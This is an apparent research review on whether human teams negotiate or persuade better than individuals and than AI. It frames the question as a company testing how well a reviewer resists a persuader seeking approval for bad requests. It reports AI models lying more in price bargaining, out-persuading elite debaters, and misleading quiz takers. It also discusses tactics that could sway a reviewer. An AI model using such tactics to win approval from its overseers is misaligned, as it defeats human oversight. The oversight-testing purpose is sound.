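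Teams and lone negotiators both believed that a team would have an advantage over a lone opponent, but a team increased the total value of the deal without reliably taking more of it than the other side did. A factory would still benefit, since half of $14,000 is more than half of $10,000. Increasing the total is less useful when a team plays the adversary in an evaluation, because the company wants to know how much a persuader can take.

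Thompson and colleagues were surprised that private meetings between team members did not increase the team's advantage. Friendship did not increase it either. Teams of friends judged the other side's interests less accurately and reached fewer integrative agreements than teams of people who were not friends.

*Negotiation teamwork* (Peterson and Thompson, 1997), a follow-up, found that teams of friends felt least united when they had to answer to a supervisor, while teams of strangers felt most united then. Among strangers, the more united teams performed better, though doing well may have made them feel united. The company can probably recruit its five persuaders separately, even if they have never met, and have them report to someone.

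By contrast, in Polzer's laboratory experiment, also published in 1996, teams outperformed lone opponents, and people thought the teams had more power and more ideas for a solution. It's hard to say which result better predicts how the reviewer would respond. A team that looks powerful might intimidate someone negotiating for himself, but a reviewer who can refuse has less reason to give way.

Polzer also found that the presence of teams worsened integrative outcomes when the negotiators were novices and improved them when they had training. A company that forms a team of five untrained employees may therefore get the disadvantages of a team without the benefits.

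### One person who asks

Even the larger total may have a simpler explanation than teamwork. *Strong or Weak Synergy?* (Hüffmeier, Zerres and colleagues, 2019) compared each team with a nominal group of the same number of individuals, as a tester should, in three negotiations where the parties could enlarge the total. The teams' advantages came from asking the other side about its interests, which an individual can also do. In the machine sale, one person might learn about January by asking when the factory needs the machine most.

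A larger group is more likely to include someone who thinks to ask, just as it is more likely to include a gifted persuader, whether or not its members work together. If 40% of people would think to ask, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three would, and that person may do as well alone as the whole team.

Hüffmeier and colleagues then tested for strong synergy, using Bayesian estimation to calculate how probable it was, given the data, that teams beat the best individuals in the nominal groups. In the analysis least favorable to teams, the probability that they did was 20%, against 80% that they did not. The evidence was less lopsided in other analyses, so strong synergy in these negotiations looks unlikely but not impossible.

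In most of the analyses, individuals also built better relationships with the other side than teams did, although the economic outcomes were comparable. This might not matter in a single sale, but the company's persuaders have to come back to the same reviewer with another request, and a reviewer who disliked the first exchange may examine the second more closely.

Trif, Curseu and Fodor (2023), in *Individual Versus Group Negotiation in Multiparty Systems*, reached a similar conclusion for negotiations among several parties. Their Romanian participants first negotiated alone and then in groups against other groups. The best individual negotiators generally did better than the groups. Only pairs showed even weak synergy, meaning that they did better than their own members' average. The comparison is imperfect because the opponents also changed from individuals to groups. Still, it gives the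 company little reason to think that five persuaders will bargain better than two.

A team's structure also affects how it negotiates. In four studies of teams negotiating with teams, Doyle, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Team Structures Limit Joint Gain in Interteam Negotiations*, found that teams with a formal leader reached agreements worth less to the two sides combined. They argue that such teams discuss their information less thoroughly, so the teams tend to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss and concentrate on claiming value. Testers shouldn't automatically do without a leader, though, because a team that concentrates on claiming value may be a better imitation of an adversary.

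### Why people distrust teams

*When are Teams an Asset in Negotiations* (Cohen and Thompson, 2011) reviews this research around three regularities: teams solve problems better than individuals, are more self-interested, and trust others less and are trusted less in return. Teams therefore do well when there are several issues and each side knows things the other doesn't. When the two sides' interests conflict, teams can do worse than individuals. They are more likely to fail to settle a dispute and end up in costly legal action, and they earn less in situations that resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

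In a prisoner's dilemma, each side chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each earns $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that side earns $15 and the other earns nothing. Each side earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both earn half as much if they both cheat as they would if they both cooperated.

Groups are more likely than individuals to fall into this trap. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons in which the parties had reasons both to cooperate and to compete, and found that groups generally dealt with each other more competitively than individuals did. They attribute this to groups feeling more fear and more greed. In the example, fear is the worry about cooperating and getting nothing, and greed is the attraction of the $15.

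*Negotiating With a Team?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, gives some reasons for this. People put their own team's needs first, and they can behave more aggressively when they can hide behind the team. Facing another team also makes people think in terms of "us" and "them", so they expect the other side to be deceitful.

*Team Negotiation and Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (Naquin and Kurtzberg, 2009) reports two studies in which people trusted a team less than they trusted its members on average, and about as much as they trusted its least trusted member. If our reviewer would rate the five persuaders 6, 6, 5, 5 and 2 out of 7 for trustworthiness, their average would be 4.8, but he might rate the team a 2. Adding a sixth person could then make the team less convincing, but could hardly make it more convincing.

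Trust in the team as a whole was also a better predictor of whether distributive negotiations would break down than average trust in its members. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the odds of failing to reach a deal rose by a factor of 23 for each one-point drop in team trust on the rating scale. If the chance of failure were initially 5%, a one-point drop would raise it to about 55%. This effect is surprisingly large, and I would not expect the exact figure to hold elsewhere.

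Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010), in *The agreement bias in negotiation*, studied negotiations in which no deal could satisfy both sides. Negotiators sometimes agree anyway, and adding one teammate made them better at walking away. This seems to be partly because a second person helps with complicated information. But lone negotiators also came across as more agreeable, a quality that a persuader could use, and agreeable behaviour went with a greater chance of agreement.

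This is a reason for the company to give the reviewer a colleague. Two reviewers may be only slightly better than one at spotting lies, but having a colleague could still make it easier to refuse. It is also a reason for the persuaders to send one person. Some of the teams' refusals presumably came from their own caution, which a persuader who will do anything to get approval won't share. But that persuader would still benefit from seeming easy to agree with.

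But a lone persuader isn't automatically likeable. Lingo, Fisher and McGinn (2012), in *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict*, point out that two people bargaining for themselves only need to interpret each other, and can form a connection, especially face to face. Someone bargaining on behalf of others has to satisfy them too. Earlier research found that such agents use threats and pressure to show their loyalty, and reach deadlock more often. If the company sends one persuader but has four colleagues watching him, he may start behaving like the team.

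Teams can also win back some trust. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment in which 284 MBA students negotiated over the rights to a television show. Some of them first spent five minutes discussing goals that neither side could reach alone, and their joint gain was 9% higher. When researchers asked professionals how they usually open team negotiations, 44% mentioned small talk and only 4% mentioned shared goals. A team of persuaders could begin by agreeing with the reviewer that everyone wants a safe release. It is less clear whether this would help them get a bad request through, because the experiment measured joint gain.

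The simplest remedy is for the team to write under one name. The reviewer can't distrust a team he doesn't know about, and the members can still share the work. However, hiding the team would not remove the competitiveness that Wildschut and colleagues describe, and that competitiveness might show in the messages.

### AI at the bargaining table

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of AI with trained people. Students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargained by text with GPT-5, a 2025 model. Each knew only their own interests, and the two sides had up to six rounds of messages to reach a deal. The researchers scored each side by its share of the total gain over walking away.

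In a distributive negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the total and the students 39.7%. In a negotiation over a job offer, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI therefore did best at the kind of bargaining that most resembles extracting a concession. But the two negotiations differed in other ways too. GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property sale, and the students had received coaching in multi-issue bargaining just before the job negotiation. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found trained students comparable to professional negotiators. If that is right, their result partly fills a gap in the Hackenburg study, which did not include experienced negotiators. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.

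When AIs bargained with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. The effect was small, with each standard deviation increase in the gap between their lie rates associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the total. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in negotiations with several issues and 46.8% in the one about price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people haggling over a price rely on claims about costs, deadlines and rival offers that the other side can't check. This is another reason for the company to let its reviewer demand evidence.

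The qualities that help a persuader reach an agreement seem to differ from those that help it win a larger share. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached deals more often but took less from the deals they reached, while agents with dominant instructions took more.

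The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly before it said anything. Its instructions made it work out its own goals, the limits of an acceptable price, what the other side probably wanted and which strategy to use. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked above 93% of its competitors for the value it claimed. The other agents also rated it among the most pleasant to deal with. A human team could also prepare well, since five people can divide up the research and have one of them do the talking.

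If the reviewer can only approve or refuse, the persuader only needs agreement, so warmth should matter more than dominance. If he can approve part of a request or attach conditions, dominance might get the persuader better terms. These are guesses based on negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to warmth and dominance from an AI as they would from a person.

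Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) adds another reason for caution about style. For a week, AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. In two of the four versions, the company assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

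Some employees' instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to what they sold, earned or paid once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. An effect that is detectable in 120,000 negotiations could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people. Even so, the stronger model mattered more here than the instructions about style.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They and the people with the stronger agent rated their deals almost identically on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The company therefore has to compare its reviewer's decisions with what he should have decided, because it can't rely on asking him afterwards whether he felt outmanoeuvred.

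Telling people they are dealing with an AI may not change the terms they accept. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players who reached a two-person deal kept an average of 5.37 points with a partner labelled as an AI and 5.26 with one labelled as human. The study's main estimate was also that players kept slightly more with an AI, but it was compatible with no difference. These figures cover only completed deals, and a persuader who needs approval can also fail because people refuse to deal at all.

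### Five persuaders or one

Whether a team makes a good stand-in therefore depends on what the reviewer can agree to. If he can negotiate over access, timing, monitoring and other conditions, a team has a real chance of finding a combination of terms that a lone persuader would miss, though one person who asks the right questions might find it too. If he can only say yes or no, a team has less of an advantage, and it could even be less persuasive than one likeable person if he distrusts groups.

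The company can find out by sending comparable bad requests from one persuader working alone, from the same persuader with the other four helping out of sight, and from all five openly. Suppose the reviewer approves 6 of 20 requests from the lone persuader, 9 of 20 with hidden help, and 4 of 20 from the visible team. If a larger test showed the same pattern, it would mean that the four colleagues helped only when the reviewer didn't know about them.

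## Does AI already out-persuade the best humans, and why?

AI's results against trained negotiators are mixed, and for a while its results at changing people's minds looked no better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 in AI's favour, measured by Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be a gap of half a point.

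Their search for studies ended in May 2025. Five months later, Hackenburg and colleagues began a series of experiments in which AI was much more persuasive than humans, even those they had picked and paid to be hard to beat.

### Who the AI was up against

The experiments consisted of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 targets. In the first three, each target rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy from 0 to 100. One statement was that the UK should keep the monarchy, even if it costs taxpayers money. A web platform then randomly assigned the target, in real time, to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat with an AI about something other than politics. Nobody told the targets whether their partner was human. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the statement again.

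Effects here are in percentage points (pp), meaning the difference from the control group on the 0 to 100 scale. If the control group finishes at 50 on average and similar people who talked to a debater finish at 58.3, the debaters' effect is 8.3 pp.

The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader. The random laypeople were ordinary online workers. The selected laypeople came from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations, and only about the top tenth were invited to face the AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which positions everyone would argue for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held more than about 10,000 such conversations.

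| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 1 week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

They had a financial incentive to persuade. The best four persuaders in each of the last three groups won between £250 and £1,000. For each conversation, selected laypeople and debaters also earned £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to the AI's, so someone 60% as persuasive as the AI would earn £9.

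The AI moved people by about 13 pp, so the debaters moved them a little under two-thirds as far. Chance could plausibly shift each lead by about 1.5 pp either way, so the AI was still clearly ahead of every group. It also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp.

A group average could hide one exceptional persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The best human, a debater, reached 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for the AI in those experiments. Because results from twenty or so conversations depend heavily on luck, their method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which could also hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's by the usual statistical test, compared with about 16 expected by luck alone if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

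People within the same group differed surprisingly little. The standard deviation was typically about 0.7 pp, so a persuader two standard deviations above their group's average would gain only about 1.4 pp. Trying out more debaters to find one as persuasive as the AI is therefore probably a waste of a company's money, at least for this kind of conversation.

The AI's lead depended on who was being persuaded. It was 8.7 pp among people who started out fairly opposed to the statement and 3.7 pp among those who started out fairly favourable, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. It was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp, compared with 7.0 pp among those who knew less). That is mildly reassuring about reviewers who know their subject, but they would presumably start out opposed to a bad request, which is where the AI's lead was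 larger.

### Coaching the debaters

In the first experiment, the debaters had practice conversations to get used to the chat window, but they never learned how persuasive they had been. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. They could also read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the target.

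They changed how they argued. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more claims that someone could check. Their effect was now 9.7 pp, the highest of any human group, but a direct comparison with their earlier performance put the improvement at only about 1 pp, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over the debaters narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. (The first figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AIs in their own experiment, which did slightly better than the average across all three.)

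Eight hours is a short time to unlearn a style of arguing that these debaters developed over an average of nine years, and they might have done better with months of feedback. But the coaching makes it less likely that they lost the first time only because nobody had shown them what worked.

### Slowing down the AI

The second experiment also handicapped the AI. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To address this difference in throughput (how much text a persuader produces in a given time), Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before replying and averaged about 51 words per reply.

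AI models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the AI's target length each day to keep its overall average close to the debaters'. The new target was (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already finished. For example, if E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

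The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a true difference of probably no more than about 1.7 points either way. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points, almost exactly its lead over the debaters.

This is the best evidence about where the AI's advantage comes from, because the researchers imposed the limits themselves and randomly assigned targets to the limited AI. But they limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A long message might persuade as well after a minute and a half as it does immediately.

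The rules of the chat may also have slowed the humans down, since they could not paste in prepared paragraphs or start typing while the target was still writing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put them at a disadvantage. A company that uses human stand-ins should let them use prepared text, because the persuader it worries about would face no such restriction.

The result also suggests an easy precaution, which is for the company to limit how much its AI can write to the reviewer about each request. This may remove much of the advantage that the AI had over debaters here. However, the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion, and a reviewer sometimes needs the long explanation.

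### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps because it lets the AI give people more information. They measured each persuader's claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation. This includes statements like "Norway has a monarchy too" but not opinions like "monarchies are more dignified". The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

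The targets' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was constrained, its scores for argument strength and for how much people learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by only 6 or 7 points, and people thought it seemed more human.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, could also account for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

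But thirteen averages are not many, and the groups differed in many ways besides the number of claims they made. A persuader who makes 37 claims also writes more, answers more of the target's objections and probably seems better informed. Any of these could explain the persuasion, even if the number of claims has no effect of its own.

The coached debaters' results also don't fit the theory well. Their claims increased by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The constrained AI made 12 claims per conversation but only tied with them. The AI gained 4.2 pp by going from 12 claims to 37, or about 2.6 pp per doubling. At that rate, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 pp. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or were better at something the count leaves out.

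*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from earlier experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. For each conversation, the researchers gave the AI model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for those instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the target's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

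The AI's instructions were randomly assigned, so they must have caused the difference, but not necessarily by changing the number of claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion in those experiments. At that rate, the 25-claim gap between the constrained and unconstrained AIs would correspond to a difference of 7.5 pp. The actual difference was 4.2 pp, so if claims do cause persuasion, later claims probably add less than earlier ones.

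Varying only the number of claims is hard. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, AIs told to avoid facts made about 7 claims in 829 words, while AIs told to stick to facts made about 33 in 1,340 words. The instruction to avoid facts also ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations. A cleaner test would keep every message at 294 words and fill some with claims and others with padding.

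Other explanations have less support. Giving the models personal information about their targets added only 0.4 pp in the 2025 experiments, although many people worry that AI persuades by tailoring its message to the individual. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that AI used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and that this could partly explain why people followed its advice. Later results from Hackenburg and colleagues did not support this explanation.

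If claims do matter, newer models may be gaining an advantage over older ones too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model with the same persuasion instructions made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. The two studies differed in other ways, so the model may not be the only reason for the increase.

### Whether the claims have to be true

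Accuracy seems to have mattered little. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the effects less well when they counted only accurate claims (R² = 0.75) than when they counted all claims (R² = 0.89). Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Instructions to use facts made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive but less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. False claims therefore look more like a side effect of making many claims than a source of persuasive power.

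An AI can still persuade people very effectively when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AIs argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AIs could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but those arguing for a conspiracy were far less effective when told to say only accurate things.

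These results are compatible. A persuader can make plenty of true claims for or against Britain keeping its monarchy, so they rarely need false ones, but far fewer true claims support a conspiracy theory. How much our reviewer would gain by insisting on accurate claims therefore depends on whether a bad request is more like the monarchy question or the conspiracy theory. Checking will expose the request if the only case for it is false, but every claim may pass if the persuader can surround it with true but unimportant facts.

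Checking also takes time. If the reviewer needs a minute for each of 37 claims, he will spend over half an hour on a conversation that took 14 minutes. He would do better to decide beforehand which two or three facts would justify approval, check those, and ignore the rest.

### Asking for real money

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with real donations, because moving a slider on a survey costs participants nothing. Each target had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

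A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 6.5p compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about three times as much. The AI's relative advantage was larger here than it was over the debaters or the canvassers in the opinion experiments, and these conversations were on the canvassers' own subject.

The donation experiment also slightly complicates the explanation based on claims. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which dense information was less effective at prompting political action than at changing opinions. The AI in the donation experiment did use facts, but targets also rated it above the canvassers on six techniques it hadn't been told to use, including emotional appeal and helping people plan to give. Those ratings may partly reflect a general good impression, since people who have just donated may think well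 of whoever asked.

The experiment shows that AI's lead extends to a small real decision, giving away part of an unexpected pound. That decision is closer to approving a request than a change of opinion is, but it is still much easier than breaking a rule at work, where the reviewer may be risking his job.

### What was left months later

In September 2026, about 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the third, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the targets to answer the same questions again. By then the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 pp and the humans' to 0.4 pp. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations when they offered people a new £1 bonus.

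So roughly 15% of the AI's original effect survived. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% had survived after one month, which suggests a steady decline. (The follow-up was not part of the plan that the researchers had registered in advance, and people who accept an invitation months later may differ from those who don't.)

This fading matters a great deal for elections, but it protects the company less, because the reviewer only has to stay persuaded until he clicks "approve".

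### Why the earlier studies found a tie

The studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined were very different from these experiments. They used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons involved a single written message with no further exchange. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI's laboratory lead carries over to the outside world, but argues that newer models and live conversation explain why AI has since pulled ahead.

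The meta-analysis offers only weak support for this. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant effect of model or format when they tested each separately. When they analyzed several factors together, live conversation appeared much more persuasive than other formats, but the same analysis suggested that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that, with only twelve results, the analysis may have been fitting noise.

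The 2025 experiments give stronger evidence about format because they directly compared conversations with 200-word messages by the same models. Conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The instructions to rely on facts gave AI a further advantage that many earlier persuaders probably lacked.

Newer models may also be more persuasive, though size seems to be only part of the reason. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would increase its persuasive effect by about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 percentage points apart.

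Weaker human opponents can't explain the change. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that some human messages in earlier research came from online workers and may have been poor. The 2026 experiments used much stronger human persuaders, and AI still beat them.

One of the studies in the meta-analysis already had some of the newer features. Liu and colleagues paid people to steer others towards a right or wrong answer in a live quiz, and compared them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 roughly tied with the humans overall.

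Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points at the start, by about a point with each question, while the humans stayed level. After quiz takers saw through one of Claude's attempts to mislead them, they followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human had no such effect. A reviewer who deals with the same AI every day might learn to distrust it in the same way, if he finds out when it has misled him. But if the AI was honest for months and then misled him once, he would have no earlier deception to learn from.

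### One person at a time

In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, each target talked to either one human or one AI. The debaters picked their issues together, but each then had to read the target's reply, think of an answer, remember the evidence and type alone. The 4.6 pp gap is therefore between the AI and a single debater. A team could share the work that seems to have held the debaters back, so the same gap may not apply to five people writing as one.

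## Could a team of humans close the gap?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests a human team against an AI persuader. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares OpenAI's o3 with people who each worked alone, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) does the same with GPT-5. In *This House Debates AI*, a language model faced 20 experienced debaters one at a time. How well a team would do can therefore only be estimated, though researchers have measured several of the relevant quantities separately.

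The team would have to close a gap of 4.1 percentage points if its members were as good as the coached debaters, or 6.0 points if they were only as good as those debaters were before coaching. It could try to do this by finding a better persuader or by dividing up the writing.

### Finding a better persuader

Suppose debaters' true effects follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.7 pp. The better of two randomly chosen debaters will be, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. For n debaters, the expected maximum in standard deviations is

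∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n−1 debaters all fall below x. Multiplying by the spread gives the gain in percentage points.

| Persuaders tried | Expected best (standard deviations above average) | Gain if the spread is 0.7 pp | Gain if the spread is 1.4 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 pp | 2.2 pp |
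| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8 pp | 3.5 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.3 pp | 4.5 pp |

With a spread of 0.7 percentage points (pp), going from 10 debaters to 1,000 improves the best debater's result by only 1.2 pp, because results on a bell curve quickly become rarer further from the average. The best of 1,000 would still be 1.8 pp short of closing the smaller gap.

The 0.7 figure is much less certain than the arithmetic. Hackenburg and colleagues used a spread pooled across their groups because the debaters' own results gave an estimate of zero. The debaters can't all have been equally good, but each held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If single conversations vary by 15 to 20 pp, as the study's margins of error roughly imply, luck alone would typically move a debater's average by about 4 pp. Real differences of 1 or 2 pp could easily go undetected.

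The tournament for online workers is weak evidence that the spread may be larger. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a spread of 0.7 pp would make the selected laypeople about 1.2 pp better than random ones. They were 2.5 pp better, but they also had more practice, more notice and better pay, which may explain the other 1.3 pp. If selection explained the full 2.5 pp, the spread among online workers would have to be at least 1.4 pp, and the best of 1,000 debaters with that much spread might barely match the AI.

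The company would still have to identify that person. Measuring one persuader's effect to within 1 percentage point would take roughly 900 to 1,500 conversations, or at least 200 hours of chatting.

Selection works better when the AI is somewhere in the middle of the human range. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21, so five people scored higher. (With 100 debates among 20 people, those rankings also depend a good deal on luck.)

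### Sharing the writing

An uncoached debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294. Five debaters writing at once would produce 270 words in that time, so matching the AI would take six. Matching it over a whole conversation would take more, because the AI's conversations averaged 6.5 turns (one message from each side) and the coached debaters' averaged only 4.7.

| Measure | AI | One debater | Debaters needed |
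|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 54 (uncoached) | 5.4 |
| Words per conversation | about 1,910 | about 290 (coached) | 6.6 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 4.6 (coached) | 8 |

The debaters' figures for whole conversations are approximate because they are based on the reported increases after coaching. By these figures, the coached debaters made about 1.6 claims per hundred words, compared with 1.9 for the unconstrained AI. More writers would therefore add claims at nearly the AI's rate, as long as they didn't repeat each other.

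There is some direct evidence that more arguments make a message more persuasive. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message containing either two arguments or six. Among those who expected to discuss the topic later, people who read six arguments changed their opinions more than people who read two. A reviewer who has to justify his decisions is in a similar position, though six arguments are far fewer than 37 claims.

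Six writers still couldn't match the AI's speed, because each has to read the target's message before starting. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of objections, whereas a target who waits a minute and a half has time to do both. But the wait didn't drive people away, since conversations with the constrained AI lasted 6.4 turns, almost exactly as long as those with the fast one.

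The rules would even have let a team take longer, since a chat ended automatically only after four minutes of inactivity. In that time, one debater could write about 136 words at the usual pace, so three debaters could have matched the AI's length. However, the target would have had to wait up to 24 minutes over six turns.

One debater can write 294 words in under nine minutes, so the persuaders don't need a team to do the typing if the company's reviewer gets his messages the next morning.

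### What a team loses

These calculations assume that six people produce six times as much as one. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus process loss, meaning what it wastes through poor coordination or lack of effort.

Brainstorming is the standard example. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments that compared real groups with nominal groups, in which the same number of people work alone and their ideas are pooled. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments, and the other four, all with pairs, found no difference. Diehl and Stroebe's own experiments traced most of the loss to taking turns, since people who are waiting may forget their ideas or decide they aren't worth mentioning. In a review of this research, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even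 the most successful remedies only brought group members up to what they would have produced alone.

That wouldn't rule out a writing team, because its members only need to be as productive as they would be alone, and people typing on separate screens can write at the same time. But the chat allowed only one message per turn, so someone would have to divide up the reply and then join the pieces. If that took 30 of the 95 seconds, each debater would have time for about 37 words, and the team would need eight people to reach 294 words.

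Without a division of labour, the writers would also repeat each other. If eight debaters each picked 4.6 claims at random from 20 well-known ones in favour of keeping the monarchy, they would produce only 17 or 18 different claims on average, far short of 37. It would be better to give one person the costs, another the history, and so on. Dividing the topics may also make people work harder. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty in which people listed uses for an object as part of a group. They came up with more when they believed that each member had a different object, probably because they couldn't count on anyone else to cover theirs.

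A team can also lose persuasive effect when it chooses between drafts. Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015), in *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, studied groups playing a game about buying a company. When members disagreed, groups tended to choose the median proposal, even if someone had made a better one. If five drafts would move the reviewer by 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12 percentage points, a team that settled on the median would send the 8-point draft instead of the 12-point one.

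Groups can do much better when a good answer is easy to recognise. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked people to work out which of ten letters stood for each digit from 0 to 9. Solvers could propose a sum such as A + B and see the answer in letters. According to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, groups of three, four and five all beat the best of the same number of people working alone. The Psychologist reports that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

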